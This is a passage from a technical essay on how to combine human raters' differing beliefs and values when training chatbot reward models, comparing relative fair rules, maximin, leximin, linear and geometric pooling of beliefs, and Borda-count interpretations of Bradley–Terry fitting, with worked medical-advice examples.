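Relative fair rules keep most of the conditions behind the belief-weighted sum. They satisfy continuity, independence of inessential expansions and a weaker Pareto principle, which requires a strict collective preference only when every rater has one. Together with belief irrelevance, these conditions make the ranking depend only on the raters' 0–1 expected utilities. Relative fair rules replace the sure-thing principle with two milder conditions.

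One of these, weak preference for mixing, concerns events to which every rater assigns probability ½. Such events exist even when raters disagree about nearly everything, as long as each rater can divide any event into less probable parts. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov then implies that the pairs of probabilities A and B assign to events form a convex set. The set contains (0, 0), for an impossible event, and (1, 1), for a certain one, so it also contains (½, ½).

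The condition requires a fair toss between outcomes $x$ and $y$ to be at least as good as one of them. It excludes a rule that scores each response by the *most* favourable weights in $M$. With A's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, that rule would score *a* and *b* at 0.6 each, but a toss between them at only 0.5. A fixed-weight sum satisfies the condition because the toss always scores halfway between the two outcomes.

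Under a relative fair rule, the toss can also be strictly better than both *a* and *b*. With the same range of weights, *a* and *b* score 0.4 each and the toss scores 0.5. Peter Diamond defended this kind of preference in the 1960s as an objection to Harsanyi, on fairness grounds like those Sprumont gives for the product rule. As with the product rule, the preference violates the sure-thing principle. If the toss beats *b*, the principle requires *a* to beat the toss with heads and tails swapped. Every rater finds the two tosses equally good, so *a* would have to beat *b*, but *a* and *b* tie.

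### When mixing in an outcome should change nothing

Restricted certainty independence, the other replacement condition, requires that two acts keep their order when both are diluted with the same outcome in the same proportion. Diluting an act $f$ with an outcome $x$ means replacing it with an act that every rater regards as giving $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and $x$ otherwise. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that such an act exists for any $f$, $x$ and $\alpha$. The condition applies only when all raters have identical 0–1 utilities.

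The example shows why a defender of maximin would want this restriction. Maximin ranks G above H, because B gets only 0.65 from H. This ranking reverses if each response is replaced by a fair coin toss between that response and *b*, which is A's worst outcome and B's best. The toss with G is worth 0.4 to A and 0.9 to B, and the toss with H is worth 0.5 to A and 0.825 to B. A is worse off than B in both tosses and does better in the one with H, so maximin ranks that one higher. If the raters shared the same values, any outcome would be worth the same to all of them, and mixing it in could not change who was worst off.

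Even with the restriction, the condition excludes the equal-weight product. Two raters might agree on every value and differ only in their beliefs. One response leads to their shared best outcome if readers follow it and to their worst if they do not, and is worth 0.9 to one rater and 0.1 to the other. An alternative gives both raters 0.4 for certain. The product ranks the alternative higher, 0.16 to 0.09. If both options are mixed half and half with the best outcome, the product ranks the uncertain response higher, 0.5225 to 0.49.

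The main theorem is that a rule satisfies the Pareto principle, continuity, independence of inessential expansions, belief irrelevance, weak preference for mixing and restricted certainty independence exactly when it is a relative fair rule. The reason is easiest to see on a graph of two raters' utilities. Weak preference for mixing means that the region of utility pairs at least as good as a given pair is convex, so straight lines can trace its edge. The slope of each line gives a ratio of the raters' weights. Restricted certainty independence makes the same slopes recur at every level of satisfaction, so one set $M$ of weights describes the whole ranking.

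The formula has the same form as Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of one cautious person who considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the least favourable one. In a relative fair rule, weights on people replace the probabilities of states.

A weaker form of restricted certainty independence fixes the proportion of the mixture and varies only the outcome. It allows a broader family, in which the developer attaches a number $\varphi(\mu)$ to each list of weights, higher for less reasonable lists, and scores a response by

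$$\min_{\mu}\Big\{\sum_i\mu_i\,U_i^*(f)+\varphi(\mu)\Big\}.$$

For two raters, suppose $\varphi$ is $k$ times the squared distance of A's weight from one half, with $k$ at least 1. The score is then the average minus $1/(4k)$ times the squared gap, so a small disagreement barely lowers the score and a large one lowers it a lot. H scores about 0.794 with $k=1$, just below G, and about 0.810 with $k=2$, just above it.

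### What it takes to reach each extreme

Removing the restriction to shared values leads to relative utilitarianism. The stronger condition, certainty independence, forbids the reversal in the tosses with *b*. Together with the other conditions, it allows only fixed-weight sums. Weak preference for mixing is then redundant. Sprumont instead derived the sum using the sure-thing principle.

One way to reach relative maximin is to extend the preference for mixing from coin tosses to all events, including those on which raters disagree. An act that gives $x$ if an event occurs and $y$ otherwise must then be at least as good as $x$ or at least as good as $y$. Relative maximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity and the other basic conditions. Anonymity is needed because a rule that follows rater A alone would satisfy the rest, since A never considers such a mixture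 worse than both $x$ and $y$.

The extended condition is demanding. Suppose response K is a plan that ends in a clinic booking. Readers who follow it see a clinician (*b*), and readers who ignore it manage alone (*a*). Rater A expects nine in ten readers to end up at the clinic, rater B expects nine in ten to manage alone, and K is worth 0.1 to each rater. The condition requires K to be at least as good as *a* or *b*, although each of those gives one rater their best outcome. If the raters instead expected 99% and 1% of readers to go to the clinic, K would be worth only 0.01 to each, and the condition would still require this. People who doubt that a tiny gain for the worst-off should outweigh any loss to others will have the same doubt about this condition.

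### A veto for the most worried rater

In another theorem, relative maximin follows from a condition called social ambiguity avoidance. The condition applies only to raters with identical 0–1 utilities, so any disagreement comes from their beliefs. If even one of these raters prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain act, the collective must also prefer the certain outcome.

Suppose 100 raters judge what a chatbot should tell someone whose back pain might have a serious cause. All of them give full recovery a utility of 1, a dangerously delayed diagnosis 0, and a clinic visit today 0.97 whatever the cause. Ninety-nine raters put the chance of a serious cause at 1%, so a home routine is worth 0.99 to them. One puts it at 5%, so the routine is worth 0.95 to that rater. The routine's average is 0.9896, so a sum with equal weights ranks it above the clinic. Social ambiguity avoidance ranks the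 clinic first. Relative maximin does too, because the lowest utility any rater gives the clinic is 0.97, compared with 0.95 for the routine.

The condition does not mention raters who want different things, yet it determines how to treat them. The argument uses the Pareto principle, continuity, independence of inessential expansions and belief irrelevance:

1. These four conditions make a response's score depend only on the list of 0–1 expected utilities it gives the raters.
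2. Take H's list, 1 for one rater and 0.65 for the other. Two raters with the same values can also produce it. An act might give their shared best outcome if some event occurs and their shared worst if it does not, with one rater certain of the event and the other giving it a probability of 0.65.
3. Compare that act with a certain outcome worth slightly more than 0.65 to both. The less confident rater prefers the certain outcome, so by the veto the collective must as well.
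4. Any certain outcome worth less than 0.65 to both is worse for everyone, and the Pareto principle ranks it lower. By continuity, the list is exactly as good as a certain 0.65, its minimum.
5. H has the same list, so it must have the same score, even though A and B disagree about values.

This argument depends on belief irrelevance. Raters who share both values and beliefs never disagree, so the veto has no effect on them. Without belief irrelevance, a rule could add up utilities whenever all raters held the same belief, use maximin otherwise, and still satisfy the remaining conditions.

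A veto has some appeal for judgments of danger. The worried rater may be a spinal nurse who has noticed a risk that the other 99 raters missed, and an average would give that warning little weight. But a rule that satisfies the four conditions cannot distinguish a low utility due to an expected injury from one due to a dislike of the outcome. A developer who finds maximin unreasonable in disputes about taste therefore has to either reject the veto altogether or, to keep it for forecasts of danger, give up one of the conditions.

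Raters also have this veto regardless of their accuracy. If each of 100 raters independently had a 1% chance of badly overestimating a danger on any given prompt, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Averaging raters within groups would reduce this problem, but also weaken the lone expert's warning.

The veto favours options with certain outcomes, which are not always the cautious ones. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the user may give up, ask a doctor or find worse advice elsewhere. The outcome of refusing is then uncertain, and a rater who fears what users will do next could veto refusal in favour of an answer whose result everyone agrees on.

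### Counting the raters above the minimum

Relative maximin ignores everyone except the least satisfied rater. A response worth 0.65 to both raters would tie with H, although A strongly prefers H and B is indifferent. This tie violates the strong Pareto principle, which requires a strict collective preference whenever some raters gain and nobody loses.

Relative leximin fixes this by breaking ties. It compares the lowest utilities first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. H therefore wins at the second step, by 1 to 0.65. Sprumont characterised the rule for lotteries in 2013. Under uncertainty, the rule follows from the strong Pareto principle, independence of inessential expansions, belief irrelevance, anonymity, the preference for mixing over all events, and separability. Separability means that raters who are indifferent between two options do not affect how the collective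 ranks them.

Leximin, however, is not continuous, so a tiny change in utilities can reverse its preference. If the alternative to H were worth 0.651 to both raters instead of 0.65, leximin would prefer it, and A would lose 0.349. Errors in estimated utilities could easily be larger than 0.001, so whether A's preference counted would often depend on noise. Leximin is also an awkward target for a reward model because no single numerical score can reproduce its ranking of all possible lists of utilities.

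A relative fair rule avoids both problems if every list in $M$ gives each rater a positive weight. With a minimum weight of 0.01, H scores 0.6535, so the alternative beats it only if it is worth more than 0.6535 to both raters. The rule stays close to maximin, but a large enough gain to A can outweigh a very small loss to B.

### Scoring each response or the whole policy

The theorems are about ranking individual acts, but training adjusts a policy, which is the set of probabilities with which a chatbot gives different responses. The developer can therefore apply maximin to each response or to the whole policy.

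Like the product rule, maximin misses the value of a mixture when it scores responses one at a time. If one response is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, and another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, both have a minimum of 0. But a policy that gives the first response with probability $q$ and the second otherwise is worth $q$ to A and $1-q$ to B. The lower of the two values peaks at 0.5, when the policy gives each response half the time. No fixed scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two responses can reproduce this ranking of policies, because the average score $q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_2$ is a straight line in $q$ and so can't peak only in the middle.

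Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for agents that act over many steps and receive several rewards. Suppose a single reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action, ranks all policies in the same order as a given rule for trading off the original rewards. They show that some weighted sum of the original rewards then gives the same ranking. No single reward can therefore reproduce a rule that ranks policies by their lowest expected reward, unless one of the original rewards is the lowest under every policy.

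Skalse and Abate describe their theorem as an extension of Harsanyi's to reinforcement learning. The extension took some work because Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every lottery over them. In reinforcement learning, however, an agent may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them.

Their theorem is about the order of all policies, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. If only the best policy has to match, a single reward can do more. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy means that even a mixed policy can be the unique optimum. A formula in Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, gives the required scores:

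$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the desired policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot starts with an 80% chance of giving response 1 and a 20% chance of giving response 2, an even split is optimal when response 2 scores about $1.39\beta$ higher. But the developer must know the desired policy before setting the scores. The scores would also depend on the starting policy, so they would no longer measure how good each response is for the raters.

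Whether the even split is desirable is an ethical question. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) defends *ex ante* fairness, which counts people's prospects before anyone knows the result, because it gives all interests equal consideration when decision makers face real uncertainty. The paper also reports an objection by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who hold that agreement matters after all uncertainty is resolved, not before. Under the even split, each rater expects 0.5, but every answer is worthless to one of them.

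The two versions of maximin give different results if we add a compromise response worth 0.45 to both raters. Scoring each response favours the compromise, because its minimum utility is 0.45 and that of each other response is 0. Scoring the policy favours an even split between the other two responses, which gives each rater 0.5 on average. Someone persuaded by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve has reason to score each response, which an ordinary reward model can do by predicting the minimum utility across raters. In the back-pain example the choice makes no difference, because F gives both raters 0.9 and mixing in G or H would only lower B's utility.

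### Scores with no common zero

Shirali and colleagues identify an obstacle to applying maximin even to individual responses. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining these rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the labels. Under mild conditions, only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) do. They note that this excludes the minimum and the product, and they favour the average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

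The problem for maximin is that labels leave the zero point of each type's scores open, so adding 10 to all of one type's scores can change which type has the lowest. Shirali and colleagues give an example, for a different purpose, in which type A assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Their numbers also illustrate this problem:

| Way of combining the rewards | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Winner |
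|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum, after adding 10 to A's rewards | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum, after adding 10 to B's rewards | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum of 0–1 normalised rewards | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 3 |

The same labels can make any of the three responses win under the raw minimum. Adding a constant to one type's rewards moves all the averages by the same amount, so response 2 keeps its lead.

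The result of Shirali and colleagues appears not to apply to relative maximin, though this is an inference. It covers only rules that score a response from the types' rewards for that response alone, whereas relative maximin also uses each type's best and worst rewards to normalise. Normalising removes any constant the developer adds to a type's rewards, so response 3 wins in all three cases.

They do warn about rules that depend on the alternatives. The Borda count, for example, scores a response by the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With the rewards in the table, raising response 3's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the Borda order of the other two responses. Relative maximin does not depend on how often an alternative appears in the data, but its result can change when a new option becomes someone's best or worst.

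### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each rater or group instead of a single one, normalise the outputs, and use maximin as the objective over all of them. Skalse and Abate point to specialised reinforcement learning methods for such problems, and MaxMin-RLHF applies the idea to language models.

The relative fair formula suggests how such training could work, because for any fixed list of weights, the weighted sum is an ordinary reward. The developer can therefore train on the current weights, check which group does worst under the resulting policy, give that group more weight and repeat. In the example with two opposed responses, more weight on A makes A's favourite more common, until B is worse off and the weights shift back towards B. With small enough steps and averaging over the rounds, the policy settles near an even split. To use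 a relative fair rule instead of full maximin, the developer keeps the weights inside $M$.

This approach requires knowing who gave each label. Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous labels is enough to recover even the ranking by average reward. They also study direct alignment methods, which train a chatbot on labels without building a reward model. Even with labels from every type on every pair, any such method guaranteed to find the best policy for the average must ignore the pairs on which the types disagree. They conclude that keeping that guarantee while using all the data requires individual reward models, which take significant compute to train and significant storage.

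## Combining beliefs and values separately

The sum, the product and the minimum all rank F above G because both raters do. Several theorists deny that this shared preference should count. They think a developer should merge the raters' forecasts into one forecast and their values into one value function before scoring the responses.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country that could get a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect foreign goods and techniques to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect only a little extra convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not fund it on the basis of this agreement.

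Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options needs reasons for the ranking, and that a preference alone is not a reason. For example, people can prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for their preferences, and in the bridge case those reasons contradict each other. He adds that this does not require the observer to oppose the bridge.

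Raters A and B, who have opposite tastes for *a* and *b*, agree on F because they also disagree about which state is more likely. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in beliefs is enough to produce such agreement. If A thought readers were 60% likely to follow the routine and B thought 59%, they could combine this event with an independent one that they both consider 84% likely. A would then put the chance that both happen at 50.4%, and B at 49.6%, so each rater would prefer "*a* if both happen, *b* otherwise" to the reverse.

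Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting and prefers it. But each must be more than five-sixths sure of winning to prefer fighting, so they could not both prefer it if they shared the same belief about who would win. Like Mongin, they conclude only that the agreement does not justify the duel; society may have other grounds for allowing it.

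Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this observation into a test, under which unanimity counts only if some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, someone may be mistaken. The preference for F over G fails the test because, with the utilities in the table, A prefers F only if more than 80% of readers will follow the routine, and B only if fewer than 20% will.

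### From agreed probabilities to a collective belief

The restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues applies only to acts whose outcome probabilities all raters agree on. If every rater is indifferent between two such acts, the collective must be indifferent too. A collective that maximises expected utility meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the raters' utility functions and its belief is a linear combination of their beliefs.

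The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since acts with agreed probabilities are lotteries. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only where beliefs agree. The proof has three steps:

1. Take an event to which every rater gives probability ½, and two outcomes $x$ and $y$ that the collective does not rank equally. Every rater is indifferent between "$x$ if the event occurs, $y$ otherwise" and the reverse. The collective must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability ½.
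2. Now take two events that look equally likely to each rater, such as two that A puts at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Mixing the first event half and half with the *non*-occurrence of the second produces an event that every rater puts at ½. By step 1 the collective does the same, so it must consider the two original events equally likely.
3. The collective's probability for an event therefore depends only on the raters' probabilities for it. Other mixtures show that this dependence is linear, so $q(E)=v_A\,p_A(E)+v_B\,p_B(E)$, with $v_A+v_B=1$.

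The condition does not require positive weights, although stronger versions do. It also allows different weights for beliefs and values, so a developer could use A's forecasts and B's values.

Brandl points out that when there are at least as many raters as outcomes, the raters' utility functions can usually be combined to give any utility function, if negative weights are allowed. The theorem then places no restriction on the collective's values. This would apply to a developer with hundreds of raters and a handful of outcomes per prompt.

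### Averaged beliefs and summed utilities

Brandl fills the gap with conditions that link the collective's rankings for different groups. Together they require the collective to average the raters' beliefs and add up their 0–1 utilities:

$$q=\frac1n\sum_i p_i,\qquad v=\sum_i \hat u_i .$$

The result depends mostly on two of the six conditions. **Restricted monotonicity** applies when a rater is initially indifferent between all acts and the collective is indifferent between $f$ and $g$. If the rater comes to prefer $f$ to $g$, the collective must too, provided that the rater's new belief about how likely $f$ and $g$ are to produce each outcome matches the collective's earlier belief.

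The proviso excludes spurious agreement. Suppose rater A valued the nurse call at 0.9 instead of 0.8, which would make A indifferent between F and G. If B, with the beliefs and tastes in the table, then joined A, a condition without the proviso would require the collective to prefer F, even though B likes F for the opposite reason to A.

**Independence of redundant acts** is a weaker form of the independence of inessential expansions described earlier. An act is redundant if the remaining acts include one that every rater finds exactly as good. The collective's ranking of the remaining acts must not depend on what raters think of the redundant ones.

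The other four conditions are simpler:

- Faithfulness makes the collective indifferent between all acts if every rater is.
- No belief imposition prevents a rater from making the group adopt that rater's belief, unless the others would have arrived at it anyway.
- Continuity and anonymity have their usual meanings.

Restricted monotonicity and faithfulness imply the condition of Gilboa and colleagues, so beliefs and utilities combine linearly. These two axioms also imply that a new rater cannot change the relative weights of the others, so each rater's weights can depend only on that rater's own preferences. Continuity and no belief imposition keep the belief weights positive, because a weight that changed sign would pass through zero, and in a group of two the other rater would then impose a belief. Independence of redundant acts makes all the weights constant, and anonymity makes them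 equal.

The proof needs at least three raters and four outcomes, and it does not cover groups whose members all have identical or exactly opposed tastes. It is unknown whether the theorem holds for two raters. A group of two raters like A and two like B satisfies the requirements and produces the same ranking as the figures below, which are for one of each.

| Response | Sum, each rater's own belief | Sum, merged belief of 0.5 |
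|---|---|---|
| F: home routine | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| G: nurse call | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| H: pharmacist | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Routine, with pharmacist as fallback | 1.585 | 1.325 |
| Routine, with nurse call as fallback | 1.7 | 1.3 |

F now comes last, although both raters prefer it to G. It scores 1.0 under any single forecast, not just the average of 0.5, because outcomes *a* and *b* each have a total utility of 1. Whatever readers do, F gives one rater the best outcome and the other the worst, while the nurse call gives both 0.8.

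The bridge and duel examples remove one reason for choosing F, but they do not show that F is worse than G. Ranking F last also requires assuming that the collective has a single belief and a summed utility function.

The single belief does make the scores more coherent. The pharmacist now scores higher than the nurse both as a fallback and when recommended to everyone.

Brandl's average leaves out raters who are indifferent between all outcomes. This makes sense in a theory based on preferences, because such a rater's choices reveal no beliefs. But it could be a serious drawback for a developer. For example, a physiotherapist who has good records of how many patients keep up a home routine, but is indifferent between all the outcomes, would have no influence on the forecast.

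### Linear or geometric pooling

The main alternative to averaging is geometric pooling, which multiplies the raters' probabilities for each state, raised to powers that add up to 1, and rescales the results:

$$q(s)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i}.$$

For raters A and B, both methods give 0.5. They differ when one rater is much more confident than the other. If one rater puts the chance that readers follow the routine at 99% and another at 50%, the average is 74.5%, but the equal-weight geometric pool is about 91%.

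Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, supports geometric pooling because it fits Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new information. He adapts the duel to have three states: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon and would win. The first gentleman assigns these states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second assigns them 15%, 15% and 70%. In this version the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, so the averaged utilities are 0.5 if the first wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 without a duel. Everyone then learns that the second gentleman has no better weapon.

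| Method | Probability that the first is stronger | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the beliefs, then update | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Update the beliefs, then average | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, whether the group favours the duel depends on whether it averages beliefs before or after updating. Before learning that there was no better weapon, the first gentleman thought this 90% likely and the second 30% likely. Averaging first therefore gives the first gentleman's revised belief three times the weight of the second's, while updating first gives them equal weight. With geometric pooling, the order makes no difference, because updating multiplies each person's remaining probabilities by a constant, and the final rescaling removes those constants.

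Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, only rules that combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically satisfy three conditions: consistency with Bayes' rule, continuity, and a Pareto condition that applies only when people share *all* their beliefs. He uses a weaker Pareto condition than Gilboa and colleagues because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. For instance, two people may both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because she thinks government advisers predicted harm and were right, and the other because he thinks they denied it and were wrong.

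Linear pooling is also consistent with Bayes' rule when everyone gave the same probability to what they later learn, because updating then leaves the weights unchanged. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in a theory of learning that restricts new information to propositions on which people agreed at the start. They also prove that, for suitable sets of propositions, any pooling rule that preserves consensus and treats each proposition independently must be linear.

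A harder problem for averaging arises when raters have different evidence. The following medical example is adapted from Mongin and Pivato. Two raters initially agree that a patient's pain has cause 1 with probability 49%, cause 2 with 2% and cause 3 with 49%. One sees a scan that rules out cause 3, and the other sees a blood test that rules out cause 1. Each now gives cause 2 a probability of about 4%, so the average is also about 4%, even though the two tests together prove that the pain has cause 2.

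The restricted Pareto condition fails here too. Suppose one treatment works for causes 1 and 3, and another works only for cause 2. Both raters give the first treatment a 96% chance of success and the second 4%, so the condition applies and favours the first. But the raters' tests together rule out causes 1 and 3, so the first treatment is certain to fail. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) observes that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their evidence. Here, each rater assigns zero probability to the cause that the rater's test ruled out, so the planner can read the test results from the beliefs.

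Geometric pooling gives the right answer, because it rules out any cause to which at least one rater gives zero probability. But a rater who ruled out the true cause by mistake would remove it for everyone. The result also depends on how the developer describes the states. If the developer merges causes 1 and 3 into "some other cause", both raters give cause 2 a probability of 4%, and so does the geometric pool. Dietrich grants that linear pooling is more robust to such changes, but replies that people's own probabilities tend to shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail.

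In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which geometric pooling matches the ideal Bayesian use of everyone's information, but they describe those conditions as restrictive. It may be better to let raters exchange evidence before they give forecasts. In the medical example, this would lead both raters to cause 2 without a pooling rule.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that one theorem should not settle both how to form a collective belief and how to weigh people's welfare. The first question is about knowledge and the second is about ethics, and different rules for pooling beliefs suit different situations. Their Pareto condition relies on events whose probabilities people nearly agree on even when they disagree about everything else. For example, people with very different weather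 forecasts would all give a chance of about one half that the tenth decimal of tomorrow's temperature is even. The condition requires the collective's utility function to be a weighted sum of individual ones but does not restrict the collective's belief, so a developer could choose whichever forecasting method had the best record.

### When a belief includes how much a state matters

These proposals treat the 0.1 in rater B's row as a forecast. Sprumont objects that a probability inferred from choices may also reflect how much a state matters to the person, as in the earlier case of the man whose wife is gravely ill.

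The same could be true of B. Suppose B thinks that half of readers will follow the routine, but cares nine times as much about the other half because they tend to be frail. B would make the choices in the table, since ½ × 1 and ½ × 9 are in the same ratio as 0.1 and 0.9. A developer who averaged B's apparent probability of 0.1 with A's 0.9 would be overriding one of B's values, the concern for frail readers, by treating it as a mistaken forecast.

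Pivato and Tchouante report that this problem was one reason Sprumont and another economist, Duffie, rejected combining beliefs and values separately. Brandl accepts that his conditions make sense only if the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state, and he mentions a person's health as a case where it may. Much of the advice that chatbots give also concerns outcomes whose utility may depend on the state.

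Dietrich describes two opposite reactions. People who regard beliefs as real mental states may become more wary of unanimity, because any agreement could hide a conflict that choices do not reveal. Strict behaviourists, among whom he places Sprumont, may reject the idea of spurious unanimity altogether. Developers need not rely only on choices, because they can ask raters what they expect to happen. If B answered "half", the developer would know that the 0.1 was not a forecast. Sprumont's objection is therefore strongest when a developer infers beliefs from labels alone.

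Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) propose a compromise that mixes a weighted sum of people's expected utilities under their own beliefs with the expected utility of a collective that holds a single belief. If the weighted sum has a share $\lambda$ and the raters have equal weights, F's total is $1.8\lambda+1.0(1-\lambda)$, while G's and H's totals stay at 1.6 and 1.65. F comes last if $\lambda$ is below 0.75, as it is when the two parts have equal shares, and first if $\lambda$ is above about 0.81.

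### Spurious unanimity under shared uncertainty

Even people with the same beliefs can agree for conflicting reasons if they are unsure which probabilities are right. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study people who consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such a person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every plausible probability, and otherwise withholds that judgment.

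In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, these values are swapped. Both politicians consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the state that favours Ann. At 80%, the reform has an expected utility of 10 for Ann, so she does not judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. The same is true for Bob at 20%.

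Kurata and Nakamura consider a principle, which they call Pareto\*, that would require the collective to share this conclusion. But at any probability $p$ for the state that favours Ann, the two expected utilities add up to

$$(100p-70)+(30-100p)=-40.$$

With equal weights, the status quo is therefore better under every belief the collective could hold. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different part of the same range.

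Their first theorem shows that the conflict is general. It assumes that, for each person, some pair of outcomes matters only to that person. Under Pareto\*, the collective can give positive weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people all share a single, precise belief, and a common range of beliefs isn't enough.

Their remedy is to apply the principle only where tastes do not conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 from the reform in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann considers probabilities of 60% to 80% plausible, and Bob 20% to 30%. Neither can endorse the reform, so the collective must not endorse it either, which rules out a collective belief of exactly 80%. In general, whenever one belief is picked from each person's range, the collective's range must include some weighted average of those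 beliefs. A developer who wanted to respect raters' hesitation would therefore need a forecaster that kept a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

### A forecaster and a value model

One way to apply this view to training, again an inference from the theorems, would use two models. A forecaster would estimate the probability $P(o\mid x,y)$ that response $y$ to prompt $x$ leads to outcome $o$. A value model $V$, trained on raters' judgments of outcomes, would estimate their summed 0–1 utility. The score would be

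$$r(x,y)=\sum_o P(o\mid x,y)\,V(x,o).$$

Raters would judge whether it is better for the user to manage alone, see a clinician or speak to a nurse, instead of comparing the home routine with the nurse call. The forecaster could learn from what happened to earlier users and use raters' guesses only where such data were missing. If follow-up surveys found that 30% of readers kept up the routine, the version with the pharmacist as fallback would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.65 = 1.455. The developer could update this score after a new survey without collecting new value judgments.

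The design requires the developer to decide what counts as an outcome, and this choice can change the ranking. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who point out that a consequence in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. The nurse call, for example, may end with the user managing alone (*a*) or seeing a clinician (*b*). Both raters may value the call at 0.8, A because A expects *a* in 80% of cases and B because B expects *b* in 80% of cases. If the developer treats the call as an outcome, G scores 1.6. If the developer treats *a* and *b* as the outcomes instead, G scores 1.0 under any merged forecast and ties with F.

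Adding up the raters' expected utilities, each calculated from that rater's own beliefs, gives G a total of 1.6 under both descriptions. A developer who merges forecasts therefore needs to follow consequences far enough that raters no longer disagree about what an outcome will lead to. For medical advice, that might mean recording the user's pain and mobility some weeks later instead of which service they contacted.

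## Ranking responses without comparing utilities between people

The rules so far all weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) notes that economists and moral philosophers have long been sceptical of such comparisons, because people's utilities have no common scale. The 0–1 scale is a common scale only by convention, and someone who finds that convention arbitrary can treat labels purely as votes.

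### Ordinary training as a Borda count

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's labels already works as a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation underlying the fitted scores back to Ernst Zermelo.

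Suppose 100 raters label every pair without mistakes. The 60 who are like A rank the responses H, F, G, and the 40 who are like B rank them F, G, H.

| Response | Preferred to F | Preferred to G | Preferred to H | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: home routine | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| H: pharmacist | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |
| G: nurse call | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |

The Bradley–Terry scores follow the last column because of a property of the best fit. For each response $y$, the wins that the model predicts must equal the wins in the data:

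$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so the response with more actual wins gets the higher score. F won 140 of its 200 comparisons, H won 120 and G won 40.

F comes first under the Borda count even though a majority prefers H to each of the other two responses. Voting theorists call a response like H a Condorcet winner, and a well-known complaint about the Borda count is that it can fail to select one. F wins here because no rater ranks it last, while 40 raters rank H last.

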